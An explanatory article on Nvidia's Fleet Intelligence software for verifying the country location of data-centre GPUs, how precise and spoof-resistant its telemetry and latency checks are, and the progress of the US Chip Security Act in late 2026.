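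Nvidia's stated purpose had also changed. In December 2025 it had emphasised the benefits to data-centre operators, but now it said it wanted to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion". According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the tool would verify the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. The announcement came three days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in the Senate about export controls.

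### What the agent collects and what stays inside Nvidia

The agent runs on the host computer and continuously sends measurements to a service that Nvidia operates. The measurements include power use and temperature, and operators can see how busy their chips are. Nvidia says the service monitors CPUs as well as GPUs, keeps an inventory, checks the hardware's health, raises alerts and verifies the GPUs' integrity. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* describes a central dashboard on NGC, Nvidia's online platform, where an operator can view the whole fleet or a single cluster.

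The agent uses three existing tools that Nvidia describes as open source. GPUd and Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) monitor the hardware, and the Attestation SDK collects evidence used to check a GPU's identity and firmware. But these tools can report only what Nvidia's drivers and the GPU's firmware make available.

| Part of Fleet Intelligence | Where it runs | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|
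| Agent and the tools it uses | Customer's computer | Source code |
| GPU firmware that supplies measurements | Customer's GPU | Machine code, without source code |
| Remote attestation | Nvidia's service | The rules for checking a report and the signed reference measurements |
| Dashboard and analysis of location | Nvidia's service | General descriptions |

Customers such as cloud companies can read the agent's published code to see which measurements leave their computers and to look for any function that accepts outside commands. Publishing the code addresses suspicions of spying better than a denial in a blog post does. But the code does not show how Nvidia combines the measurements, how long it keeps them or what it gives to American officials. On the five-level scale of disclosure, the agent is at the source level, while the part of the service that locates chips is at the architecture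 level at best.

The new requirement makes these gaps more important. In May 2026, a customer who was uneasy about them could decline to install the agent, but a foreign neocloud that wants to follow Nvidia's rules no longer can. Companies that rent chips from a neocloud also have an interest in what the agent reports, although they do not install it themselves. *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* (Seyfferth, 2026) therefore covers both what the service collects and what these tenants should clarify.

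An open agent also creates a problem for the auditor, because it runs on a computer the customer controls, and a dishonest customer could modify it to send false measurements. Remote attestation helps only partly, because it would not reveal a modified agent or a modified driver on the host computer. It is unclear which of the other measurements, if any, the GPU signs.

Keeping the agent's code secret would not solve this, since a determined customer could alter the machine code or the data going into it. It would be better for the GPU to sign every measurement that matters for an audit, which Nvidia could do and still publish the agent's code.

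### How precisely the service can locate a chip

Public descriptions of the location method are brief and do not fully match, though they are compatible. Reuters' sources mentioned confidential computing features. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reported that the service uses server telemetry and communications latency (the time messages take to travel) to judge whether chips are at authorised locations. The dashboard groups machines into "compute zones", which Nvidia defines as machines "enrolled in the same physical or cloud locations". The word "enrolled" suggests that customers state where their machines are and that the service checks this against the other evidence. Nvidia does not seem to have explained how the service weighs the different kinds of evidence.

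The only reported precision is country level. Whether timing can achieve even that depends on how far the chip is from the nearest trusted server. If Nvidia had a server in Singapore and a chip there answered within 5 milliseconds, the chip could be no more than about 500 kilometres away by fibre, or 750 kilometres if the signal travelled at the full speed of light. The answer would prove that the chip was not in Shenzhen, in southern China, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore.

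The same measurement could not show that the chip was in Singapore rather than Malaysia. The Malaysian city of Johor Bahru is about 25 kilometres from central Singapore. That distance adds a quarter of a millisecond to the round trip, and ordinary network delays can easily be larger. The confusion might not matter much to an American official worried about China, but it would matter if the export licence named a particular data centre.

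A slow answer is harder to interpret, because a chip that takes 40 milliseconds to respond might be in Shenzhen or on a busy network in Singapore. Repeating the test helps, since the fastest of many answers is the most informative. The service would then need a rule for when a chip that never answers quickly should be inspected, and a stricter rule would produce more false alarms.

The timing also has to involve the GPU itself. If Nvidia timed only the agent, a smuggler could leave the host computer in Singapore, move the GPUs to China and have the agent answer as before. Timing the GPU's own signature on a fresh nonce would prevent this, but it is unclear whether Fleet Intelligence does this. Nvidia also does not appear to have published the locations of its servers, the margin of error or the results of any attempt to spoof the system.

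Fleet Intelligence can also provide evidence without measuring distance. If a neocloud registers 10,000 GPUs and 300 of them stop reporting, an auditor can ask to see those 300. But chips also go offline for innocent reasons. If, hypothetically, 2% of the chips are usually away for repair, about 200 are missing on any given day, and someone who diverted 20 more might go unnoticed for a while. A list of serial numbers would help distinguish smuggled chips from those under repair, which should eventually come back.

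The service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes. Its main weakness against smuggling is that it works only on machines where somebody has installed its software agent. It could reveal that an honest customer has lost some chips, or make it riskier for a registered neocloud to resell them, but a smuggler who gets chips from another kind of buyer would not install the agent.

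### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026, three months after Nvidia announced its software, the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Chip Security Act. The association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Bill Foster, a Democratic member of the House science committee and a cosponsor of the bill, gave a very different impression of Nvidia's own view in an MIT Technology Review interview published on 12 November. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures. He summed up their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this."

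Nvidia did not confirm this. Foster acknowledged that the representatives "never put anything in writing", and Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reported that the company had not responded to the magazine's requests for comment. The account therefore relies on the memory of one politician who wants the bill to pass. It also doesn't specify what the representatives thought they could do, how soon, or how well it would withstand an attack.

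That last uncertainty matters because, by the time of the interview, the bill had come to accept several quite different options: facility inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips. The strictest option was a "ping", in which a GPU signals its location when it comes online. Hardly anyone could call an inspection infeasible, so the disagreement was presumably about the ping.

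Nvidia's own product is better evidence than the private conversations of whether chips can be tracked by country. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Eighteen days after the Foster interview appeared, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for foreign neoclouds. This makes it hard to argue that country-level tracking is infeasible when the chip's owner cooperates.

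The association could still be right about a more demanding system. Fleet Intelligence does not show that Nvidia could put a reliable ping on every exported chip within 180 days, or that the ping would keep working if the owner tried to block it or relay it from another country. The rudimentary H100 location check does not show this either, because its makers have published no accuracy figures. Nvidia is best placed to settle the question because it controls the firmware and receives data from many chips. It could publish an error rate and invite outsiders to try to fool the system.

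Foster did not ask Nvidia why it had not adopted such tools voluntarily. One plausible reason in 2025 was the Chinese market, where any tracking function would have strengthened the suspicions about the H20. By December 2026 Nvidia had less to lose there. It had told investors not to expect revenue from China, although it still sold $2.4 billion worth of less advanced chips there in the previous quarter, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

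### The bill's status in December 2026

As the Chip Security Act moved through Congress, its supporters gave exporters more ways to comply. A July 2025 draft in the files of the U.S. House listed periodic on-site audits, certification by companies, and pings checked through a trusted "landmark" server at a known location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended bill on 26 March 2026. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Chairman Brian Mast presented the bill as a way to keep chips away from the Chinese military.

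The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which summarizes the amended version, describes the possible mechanisms as on-site audits, "legal attestations" or location trackers. A legal attestation is a company's formal statement about its chips, not a message that a chip signs with a secret key. If exporters relied on audits and legal attestations, they would not need a hardware-enabled mechanism, and the law would give manufacturers no new reason to build or publish one.

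The office expected administrative costs of about $12 million between 2026 and 2031. The Bureau of Industry and Security would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, to write the regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress. The estimate does not cover what chip makers would spend on developing a location check.

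In June 2026 Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, proposed another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* begins with an assessment of possible mechanisms, which the Commerce Department would start on the day the law took effect. The department would have to carry it out "in robust consultation with the public", in whatever way it considered appropriate. The 2025 versions had no such requirement. Consultation could let independent researchers point out flaws before manufacturers built a mechanism into millions of chips, but only if the department released enough technical detail.

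The bill was close to becoming law on 4 December 2026. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had for the first time signalled support for a group of chip export bills. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker who needed to approve attaching three of them to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of the three is the Chip Security Act. The other two would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips.

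In this form, the Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Fleet Intelligence already does some of both. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, wants exported chips "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Nvidia's software reportedly offers that level of precision. Huang acknowledged at the Senate hearing on 3 December that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

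Congressional leaders had not yet released the combined defence bill when Scott agreed to the addition, so it was unclear whether the bill would keep the classified annex and confidentiality instruction from the 2025 versions, or Huizenga's requirement to consult the public.
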